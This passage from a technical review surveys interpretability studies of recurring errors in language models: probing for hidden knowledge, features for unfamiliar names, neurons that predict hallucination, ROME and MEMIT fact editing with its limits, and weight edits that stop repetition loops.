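Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found that how well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to read is "Hartford". The table gives AUC values for the chat version of Mistral. AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

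| Method | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer's last token | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The second row uses activations from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so it must reflect something about the question, perhaps how hard it is for this model. The last row suggests that the activations also carry information about the particular answer.

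Orgad and colleagues also tried each probe on nine datasets other than the one it was trained on. The probes rarely did better than the logits alone, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that these models have several separate signals of correctness rather than a universal one. Someone investigating why a model repeats a wrong answer to a sum therefore can't rely on a probe trained on trivia.

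### Twenty-nine times Caerleon

The same study sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. When asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the chat version of Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and gave the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. Orgad and colleagues call an error consistent if the same wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples. For other questions, the model gave the right answer and a wrong one about equally often, or gave more than ten different answers.

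The researchers then had the probe choose one of the 30 answers. The table compares its accuracy with that of two simpler rules, greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) and a majority vote.

| What the model does over 30 samples | Greedy | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gives the right answer | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Gives right and wrong answers about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
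| Repeats a wrong answer but is right at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |

The third row contains cases like Caerleon. The majority vote fails on all of them by definition, and a random draw from the 30 samples is right 15 percent of the time. The probe's 53 percent is a little less impressive than it looks, because such questions may have only two or three distinct candidates. In the Caerleon case, choosing at random between the two names would be right half the time. But a rule that favoured rare answers would fail on the questions in the first row, where the probe still chose correctly 89 percent of the time. So the probe does seem to detect something about the answers themselves.

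Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring true text. The selection experiment can't confirm this, because it involves choosing among finished answers without changing anything inside the network.

Another test measured how well probes could identify the type of error from the activations behind a single answer. On trivia, consistent errors were the hardest type to identify in all four models, with AUC values of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers. Consistent errors were easier to identify on the other two datasets. Probes may therefore have difficulty distinguishing a wrong fact that a model repeats from a right one, and so be most likely to miss the errors of most interest here.

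### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea behind the Caerleon example into a measurement. They take a set of candidate answers to one question and a method that gives each candidate a score:

```
K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)
```

A model has hidden knowledge if a method that reads its activations gets a higher average K than any method that uses only its output probabilities. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to say which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

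| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

For the middle column, the researchers showed the model a candidate answer and asked whether it was correct. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, and K measures only this ordering. The probe's scores are all below one half, though, so a cutoff of one half would label all six answers wrong.

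The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. In all 12 combinations of model and topic, the probe had a higher K than any score based on outputs, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B, so the amount of hidden knowledge seems to depend heavily on the model.

For 56 percent of the questions, none of a thousand sampled answers was right. The researchers added the right answer to the candidates by hand, and for 9 percent of all questions the probe scored it above every wrong answer. The probe had learned from questions the model answered correctly, with the model's own top answer as the positive example. A preference for likely answers can't explain this result, because it would have lowered the score of an answer that never appeared in the samples. The probe might still have favoured names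 that sound real over names the model had made up. Testing it on the same names paired with a different subject would show how much this matters.

Judging an answer may also be easier than producing it. When a probe scores "Blaenavon", the name is already in the text, so the early layers can add whatever the model has stored about the town. To write the name, the model has to retrieve it from the description. A fact stored only in the direction from name to description, as in the reversal curse, could then appear as hidden knowledge. This is a conjecture, but it fits the study's finding that, in every setting, asking the model whether a candidate was true ranked the answers better than the probability of writing them did.

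The practical gain is small so far. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among a thousand samples gave 23.7 percent accuracy, compared with 21.2 percent for greedy decoding. Accuracy rose to 32 percent when the correct answer was added to the samples by hand.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Hidden knowledge can also be demonstrated without a probe, by finding a wording under which the model gives the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that pass three checks:

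1. The model answers the plain question correctly in one greedy run and in five samples.
2. It answers wrongly when the same question follows a harmless introduction.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold, chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible.

In one introduction, a schoolchild asks for help with a project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, face a hard test, and Bob, the weaker student, has to answer. Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, between 10 and 40 percent of the errors that passed the first two checks also passed the third. Chat models were more confident than base models when they were wrong. With the schoolchild introduction, about a fifth of the errors made by Mistral's chat version had a first-token probability of at least 90 percent, while about a fifth of the base version's errors had a first-token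 probability of at least 50 percent.

Many of these errors occurred on the same questions under both introductions. When Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by token probability, 18 to 36 percent of the questions that a model got confidently wrong under either introduction were confidently wrong under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 3 to 13 percent. They compared only which questions the model got wrong, so its wrong answers may have differed between introductions.

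The story about Bob is a questionable test. A model that continues a text about a weak student may write a wrong answer because it fits the story. This objection is weaker for the schoolchild introduction, since nothing in it suggests that the answer should be wrong.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) followed up in *HACK* by using steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. They reasoned that steering can only bring out a fact the weights already contain. Steering reduced errors by up to 22 percent on questions the model could otherwise answer, and by less than 8 percent on questions it consistently failed. The difference supports their way of sorting errors, although most errors of both kinds remained.

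Whether a fact is classed as known or missing depends on how one tests for knowledge. *HACK* counts a fact as missing if the model consistently fails to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues' standard would class some of those facts as known, because a probe could still rank the right answer first.

### Names that seem familiar

A model's internal computation also determines whether it answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

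Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature of the second kind was active on the made-up names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (as a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (as a Beatles song). It was active in all four categories, so it isn't specific to obscure athletes.

The researchers then strengthened each feature by adding a vector to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it declined slightly less often than usual, and it made up an answer about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the model may have been far outside its normal range.

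A change to the weights gave cleaner evidence. For a direction *d* of length 1, the researchers removed the part of every output vector *v* that points along *d*:

```
v_new = v − (v·d) d

example:  v = (5, 0),  d = (0.6, 0.8)   →   v·d = 3   →   v_new = (3.2, −2.4)
```

The new vector is orthogonal to *d*. After this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, no component could write the unknown-name feature, and the model declined to answer far less often. These interventions had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from base models but affected chat models, so later training probably used a distinction already present in the base models.

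Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name feature reduces later heads' attention to the name. In the usual account of factual recall, these heads extract the subject's attributes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tends to decline by default, and features for familiar names suppress that tendency. The model can invent an answer when a name is familiar enough to trigger this suppression but the model has little stored about it. This account emphasises the features for familiar names, whereas in Gemma, removing the signal for unknown names had a much larger effect than boosting the signal for known names.

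Either account explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it would invent the same answer each time. For that, something else has to make one name or date more likely than the others. Otherwise the answers should vary, as they did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for one person.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for individual MLP neurons that accompany errors. The team, from Tsinghua University, drew ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. For each neuron, they measured its share of the MLP block's output at the answer's tokens:

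```
contribution of neuron j  =  length of (activation × output vector)  /  length of the block's whole output
```

Rescaling a neuron's weights does not change this number, so it avoids one of the problems with static scores. But the number has no direction, so it does not indicate which answer the neuron makes more likely.

A classifier was then trained to tell wrong answers from right ones using these contributions. Training penalized the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients (an L1 penalty), which sets most of them to exactly zero. The neurons with positive coefficients are called "H-Neurons". The table compares them with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Its last column covers questions about things that don't exist.

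| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 neurons | Trivia: H-Neurons / random | Invented things: H-Neurons / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78% / 62% | 91% / 81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 77% / 62% | 72% / 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70% / 56% | 43% / 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 83% / 68% | 97% / 70% |

Very few neurons are enough to predict many of the errors. But the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B did worse on invented things than one using random neurons.

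To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors usually made the models more likely to accept a false premise (for example, that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, drop a correct answer when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The effect was weaker in larger models. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one result of it.

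The same neurons predicted errors in the base models, before any chat training. This suggests pretraining produces these neurons, although a neuron could predict errors in both the base and chat models but affect behaviour in only one.

### A second look at the same neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with three sets of questions. The two to nine neurons selected each time again predicted errors, very well on biomedical questions (AUC 0.97 for Gemma) but poorly on ordinary web questions (0.63).

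Switching the neurons off slightly lowered accuracy, from 49.6 to 47.2 percent for Gemma on trivia and from 48.6 to 47.7 percent for the medical model on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues report that switching off random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce these effects, and they count the result as support for a causal role. But if the neurons were causing wrong answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Accuracy may have dropped because the scoring treats a refusal as a wrong answer, so a less compliant model could lose points by refusing more often.

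They also found that the selection of neurons was partly arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and a classifier needs a total coefficient of 1 on the pair:

| Coefficients | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The L2 penalty is smaller when the two neurons share the coefficient. The L1 penalty is the same however the coefficient is divided between them, so with real data, small chance differences determine which neuron is selected. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three sets, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one neuron that was not selected. At most a quarter of the same neurons ranked at the top under an L2 penalty. No neuron was selected for all three sets.

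The list of H-Neurons is one of many that would predict errors about equally well. An auditor could use it to flag likely errors, but finding the cause of a recurring answer would also require testing the neurons correlated with those on the list.

### Wrong answers copied from the prompt

Some repeated errors come from the prompt. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts containing worked examples with either correct or incorrect answers. They then decoded a prediction from each intermediate layer, as if the network ended there.

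Prompts with correct and incorrect examples led to similar predictions in the early layers. The predictions diverged after a "critical layer", and with incorrect examples the accuracy fell steadily from layer to layer. A model's predictions could therefore be more accurate halfway through the network than at the end.

The researchers traced part of this loss of accuracy to attention heads in late layers that attend to the false answers in the examples and copy them. They call these false induction heads because, like ordinary induction heads, they copy from earlier in the text. Ablating them reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, since it shows that the heads contribute to the wrong answer.

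The same process might happen in a long conversation. If a model gives a wrong answer, that answer becomes part of its next prompt, and heads of this kind could copy it.

### Four kinds of recurring error

Together, these studies suggest four sources of a recurring wrong answer, which call for different tests:

| Kind of error | Source of the wrong answer | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
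| Never learned | General tendencies, such as the commonest answer to questions of that type | The model gives the same answer for other obscure subjects |
| Learned wrongly | A false fact stored in training | The answer survives rewording, and a probe also scores it as right |
| Known but not selected | A competing answer with a higher logit | The right answer appears under another wording, or a probe ranks it first |
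| Copied from context | False text in the prompt | The error disappears without that text, or after ablating the heads that copy it |

The second kind has the least direct evidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out cases in which a model is certain of a false fact it has learned. Such cases are hard to detect from the model's activations, because these might look the same as for a true fact. Such cases could partly explain why probes struggle to recognise consistent errors on trivia.

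The first kind is hard to establish for a different reason. A probe may fail to find the right answer because it is a poor probe or is applied to the wrong layer. Gekhman and colleagues tested only linear probes, so their figures could understate what the models contain.

Kalai and colleagues explain errors by how models are trained, and their argument fits the first kind of error best. It applies to models that can't tell true statements from plausible false ones, as judged by a classifier that uses only the probabilities a model gives to statements. The argument is therefore compatible with hidden knowledge, where probes can tell true from false using the activations of some models. In the Volvo example, the classifier would fail because the probabilities favour BMW, even though the activations contain enough information to identify the correct answer.

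To reduce hallucination, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers instead of adding more hallucination tests. This could discourage models from guessing about facts they never learned, but it would probably do less to reduce confident errors. Simhi and colleagues tried three methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain. All three failed to catch a substantial share of the errors, even though the models could answer the same questions correctly in their plain form.

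## Editing a stored fact to test where it is kept

Causal tracing suggested that middle-layer MLPs look up a subject's attributes at the last token of its name. If those weights store a fact, editing them should change the answers that depend on it and no others. Meng and colleagues tested this with rank-one model editing (ROME).

### The smallest change that replaces one fact

ROME treats an MLP block's output matrix W as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the list of neuron activations at the last token of a name. The value is the vector W*k*, which the block adds to the residual stream. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

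1. It runs the model on "The Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activations, which gives the key *k\**.
2. It searches for a value *v\** that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. It changes W so that *k\** produces *v\**:

```
W_new = W + (write vector)(read vector)ᵀ

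read vector   =  C⁻¹ k*
write vector  =  (v* − W k*) / (read vector · k*)
C             =  sum of k kᵀ over keys from ordinary text
```

Many matrices would turn *k\** into *v\**, and ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys the least, measured by the sum of squared changes. The term it adds is rank-one, like the parts in a parameter decomposition, but it is a new part, whereas the emoticon edit rewrote an existing one.

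In a simple example, a block has two neurons and outputs two numbers, a push towards "Seattle" and a push towards "Paris". Ordinary text is represented by four keys (1, 0) and one key (0, 1), so the first neuron is used more often.

```
W = [ 3  2 ]  Seattle      C = [ 4  0 ]      k* = (1, 1)    W k* = (5, 0)
    [ 0  0 ]  Paris            [ 0  1 ]      v* = (0, 5)

read vector   =  (0.25, 1)
write vector  =  (−5, 5) / 1.25  =  (−4, 4)

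W_new = [ 3  2 ]  +  [ −1  −4 ]  =  [ 2  −2 ]
        [ 0  0 ]     [  1   4 ]     [ 1   4 ]
```

| Key | Output before (Seattle, Paris) | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Common key (1, 0) | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Rare key (0, 1) | 2, 0 | −2, 4 |

The edit works, and the common key still favours Seattle, but the rare key now favours Paris, which was not intended. Changing both neurons equally would have moved the common key to Paris as well, so using C limits unintended changes but can't prevent them when keys overlap.

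### Rewordings and neighbours

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they wrote for the test. They edited GPT-2 XL 7,500 times, one fact at a time, and compared the probabilities of the old and new answers.

| | New answer preferred, edited prompt | New answer preferred, rewordings | Old answer preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22% | 25% | 78% |
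| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |

Fine-tuning, which trains the layer on the new statement, also made the model give the new answer for many subjects that the edit should not have affected. ROME mostly avoided this. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, not more probable than every other token.

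ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change its output when it is prompted for a landmark in Seattle, a limitation similar to the reversal curse.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, divides each change among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J) and finds one update per layer for the whole batch:

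```
update = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹      K₁ = keys of the new facts
                                   R  = new values minus what W gives now
```

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to produce its value exactly, while MEMIT balances fitting new facts against preserving old ones. In the two-neuron example, MEMIT's formula would move the Space Needle's output only 56 percent of the way, to about (2.2, 2.8), just enough to put Paris ahead.

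The researchers then used MEMIT to write 10,000 true facts from a question-answering dataset into GPT-J's weights. The model's accuracy on the questions rose from 26 percent to 97 percent, and it answered 90 percent of reworded questions correctly. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at about 27 percent. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, accuracy fell to 21 percent on the edited facts and 1 percent on unrelated ones.

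### Facts that follow from the edited one

If an edit gives Prince a brother, other facts have to change too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark to test whether they do. They counted only successful edits and questions for which the model already knew the relevant facts. The table gives ROME's accuracy in GPT-2 XL, with examples for an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

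| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 27% |
| A further fact about the new answer | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | 38% |
| Reaching the subject through another fact | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 38% |
| Other facts that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 38% |

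The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because the model had answered all of those questions correctly before the edit and got nearly two thirds of them wrong afterward. Tests on other subjects, such as Millikan, would miss this damage. Accuracy was much higher, at least 87 percent in every setting, when the question used another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Rogers Nelson".

The way ROME works may explain some of these failures. The new value appears only when the network produces Prince's key at the edited layer, but the question about Paisley Park Records does not mention him. The model may identify Prince as the label's founder only in later layers or at a later token, where the edit has no direct effect. Cohen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

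Leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, worked better than ROME. In LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 29 percentage points higher on average. So the model could work out many of the fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but it was worse at this when ROME had edited the fact into its weights. In a sample of 200 failures from LLaMA after ROME edits, the model gave its old answer in only about a fifth, declined to answer in 45 percent and wrote something wrong or unrelated in the rest.

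### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL at different layers and tokens. On average, edits carried over best to reworded prompts when they were made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly where the effects in causal tracing had been strongest. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately at nine of its 28 layers. For every fact and layer, they compared two numbers:

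```
edit success    =  (P_after(new) − P_before(new)) / (1 − P_before(new))

tracing effect  =  (P_restored(old) − P_corrupted(old)) / (P_clean(old) − P_corrupted(old))
```

The editing score is 1 if the edit makes the new answer certain. The tracing effect is 1 if restoring clean MLP activations around the edited layer fully brings back the old answer. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there.

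They weren't. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where the tracing effect was stronger. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success they could predict:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
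| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain once the layer was known. Success on rewordings varied much more, but adding the tracing effect to the layer raised the share of that variation explained only from 27.9 to 30.3 percent. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

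Causal tracing measures how a model recovers a true fact, so inserting a false one may be the wrong edit to compare it with. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing goals with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. One of their prompts, about the Autonomous University of Madrid, ends with "is located in", which GPT-J should complete with "Spain".

| Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variation explained |
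|---|---|
| Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Make it give the answer it gives when the name is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Make it answer "Spain" even when the name is noisy | 3.2 points |

The third row is the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help erase it. The last goal copies the causal tracing set-up almost exactly, but the choice of layer still mattered far more than the tracing results.

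### Overriding an answer without touching its source

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add. Suppose layer 17 adds 4 to the logit of "Spain", and an edit at layer 6 eventually adds 10 to the logit of "Sweden". The model now answers "Sweden", but layer 17 may still add 4 to "Spain". They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this idea, and they find it puzzling that the choice of layer to edit matters so little when later layers depend on what earlier ones write.

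They also think that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing finds activations that carry the information on its way to the answer, while editing finds places where a change to the model can change the answer. This doesn't invalidate the tracing results, which, averaged over facts, did point to the subject's last token, where ROME works best. But the experiments cover only short English prompts about simple facts, and models no larger than GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

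If editing layer 6 removes a recurring wrong answer, this shows that layer 6 can determine the answer, but not that the error came from there. A failed edit is also weak evidence against a location, since the method may have been unsuitable. To support a claim about location, the researcher could make equally careful edits at randomly chosen places and check whether those edits work less well.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did much the same for edits to activations. They adapted training methods normally used to align a whole model so they could find the best possible edit at any chosen location. In their example, the evidence for one location had looked strong, but the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour is encoded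 at the edited location.

Deleting a stored item is more informative when a network has only one copy of it, as in the fact tables that Claude wrote for Ok and Lee. In those tables, scoring each option by its single best row gave 49.1 percent accuracy, compared with 50.8 percent when using the whole table. Deletion is harder to interpret in Llama and Qwen models because Hochman and colleagues found alternative routes in them.

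Finding where a model was edited is easier than finding where it stored the original fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one change ROME makes to a weight matrix can reveal which layer someone edited.

### What newer tests count as success

Many editing studies score answers with *teacher forcing*, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. The tester gives the model the question and the correct answer, then checks its prediction for each token of that answer. If the answer is "New York City", the model sees "New York" before it has to predict "City", even if it would have started with "Los". In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), every method scored lower when the model had to write the answer itself, and the weaker methods lost the most.

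Another test checks whether the model has learned the meaning of the edit. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that models edited with either "X is Y" or "X is not Y" tended to answer "Y", whether the question was "X is" or "X is not". The paper suggests that edits may often rely on a shortcut to the target word instead of changing what the model represents about the subject. This would also fit the poor results on ripple effects.

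### Thousands of edits in a row

Correcting a model's errors as they turn up means making edits one after another. ROME's matrix C protects only the keys of ordinary text, so a later edit can undo an earlier one. Small disturbances like those in the two-neuron example also add up. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), sequential edits to GPT-J increasingly damaged neighbouring facts, and ROME undid almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT.

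AlphaEdit, a newer method, takes earlier edits into account. In a test with 10,000 sequential edits, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, but that both had failed after 2,000 edits. By then the models had also become much worse at classifying the sentiment of sentences. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links such failures to the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effect. General abilities depend heavily on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting these directions helped in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

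*HiEdit* (2026) also reports that its own method keeps working through 20,000 edits, while several older ones score close to zero after 8,000. Such claims need independent checks. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, MOSE, preserves the general abilities of LLaMA3-8B. But when *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on longer, free-form texts in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on three language tasks fell nearly to zero by 500 edits. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the model and the kind of edit differed.

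A model can have this damage and still score perfectly on the edited facts. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 sequential edits with five pairings of model and editing method. In three of the pairings, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell to chance, although every edit still counted as successful and the usual check on unrelated facts showed no problem.

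Anand also looked for damage that MMLU would miss. Using only unedited facts, he measured how strongly a model favored its remembered answer over a different one in a passage it had just read. After 1,000 cautious LoRA edits to Qwen2.5-7B, the model's MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places, but the strength of this preference varied 36 percent less from case to case. Anand concludes that the model had become worse at selecting which passages to rely on.

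## Why models get stuck in loops, and two repairs made in the weights

Sometimes a model repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the open model Qwen3.5-27B repeats one sentence 549 times on a maths problem and never answers. Researchers have stopped such loops with several very different weight edits, so loops are a good test of what a successful edit reveals about the cause of a fault.

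### How a loop keeps itself going

A model's output becomes part of its next input. Once a sentence has appeared twice, induction heads can find the earlier copy and raise the logit of the token that came next in it. Each further copy gives these heads another place to read the same token from, so its lead over other tokens tends to grow. In the invented example below, the copied token has one competitor, its lead grows by one logit per copy, and the sentence is ten tokens long.

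| Copies so far | Lead in logits | Chance of copying the next token | Chance of copying all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 4% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 83% |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 98% |

One accidental repetition usually leads nowhere, but after four copies the model will probably write a fifth.

The sampling settings can then make it impossible to leave the loop. Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, often 95 percent, and discards the rest. If the copied token's probability alone exceeds that share, it is the only token left to draw. Some programs also apply a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. The amount doesn't grow with the number of copies, so the copied token remains the most likely if its logit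 leads the others by more than the penalty.

Studies of individual components are consistent with this feedback explanation. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, compared activations before and after models began to repeat themselves and found neurons that become more active as the repetition continues. *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in LLMs* (2025) reports that induction heads come to dominate the logits during a loop, leaving other heads little influence. However, a component that grows more active during a loop may be responding to the repetition without having started it.

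Repetition may also have more than one mechanism. *Repetitions Are Not All Alike* (2025) compared repetition in prompts that call for copying with repetition that arises from ordinary text. The first kind relied on a specialised group of attention heads. Repetition from ordinary text appeared early in training and had no clear circuit.

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives them many chances to fall into a loop, often one that begins with "Wait". *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) cites Liquid AI's finding that 22.9 percent of Qwen3.5-4B's responses looped when the program always chose the most probable token. Training the model to avoid the first token of a loop cut this to 1 percent. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis and colleagues, 2025) attributes loops to errors in learning. If the step that would make progress is hard to learn,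 the model may give more probability to an easier step it has already taken. A higher temperature makes loops less common but doesn't correct these errors.

### Astra reverses a direction in two layers

Qwen3.5-0.8B, the language model that GPT-6 Astra repaired in the weight-space programming study by Takehi and colleagues, loops far more than the larger models in its family. With written reasoning switched on, 93 percent of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. When Kundu repeated the measurement, every answer that the unedited model finished was correct, so its low score came entirely from unfinished answers.

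Astra could analyse and change the weights in Python and had a budget of 50 forward passes, each on a batch of practice problems, but it had no gradients. It traced the loops to a single direction that the MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. In each of these two layers, it changed the output vectors of 64 neurons. Each vector has 1,024 weights, so it changed 131,072 weights in total, or 0.016 percent of the model. The table gives the reported results for three budgets and the scores on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and IFEval (a test of following instructions).

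| Forward passes | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 25.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

Several accounts say that Astra removed the direction, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the unknown-name feature. When Syed compared the published weights with the originals, the change turned out to be much stronger than that. Removal subtracts an output vector's component along the direction once, while Astra's edit subtracts it six times. For an output vector *w* and a direction *u* of length 1:

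```
Astra's edit:   w_new = w − 6 (w·u) u

example:  u = (1, 0),  w = (3, 4)
          removal gives (0, 4),  Astra's edit gives (−15, 4)
```

The neurons now push five times as hard in the opposite direction.

Some evidence links the direction to looping. In the unedited model, the 64 neurons write 40 to 56 percent more along it in looping text than in text that reaches an answer. But reversing and amplifying the signal both removes a possible cause of loops and adds a strong opposite signal, which could disrupt loops that have other causes.

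### Claude changes the output instead

Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same model and the same three budgets, plus average activations from the practice runs, which Astra may not have had. The prompt didn't mention loops or Astra's solution. Claude found the loops in its first practice run each time and fixed them at the output end of the network.

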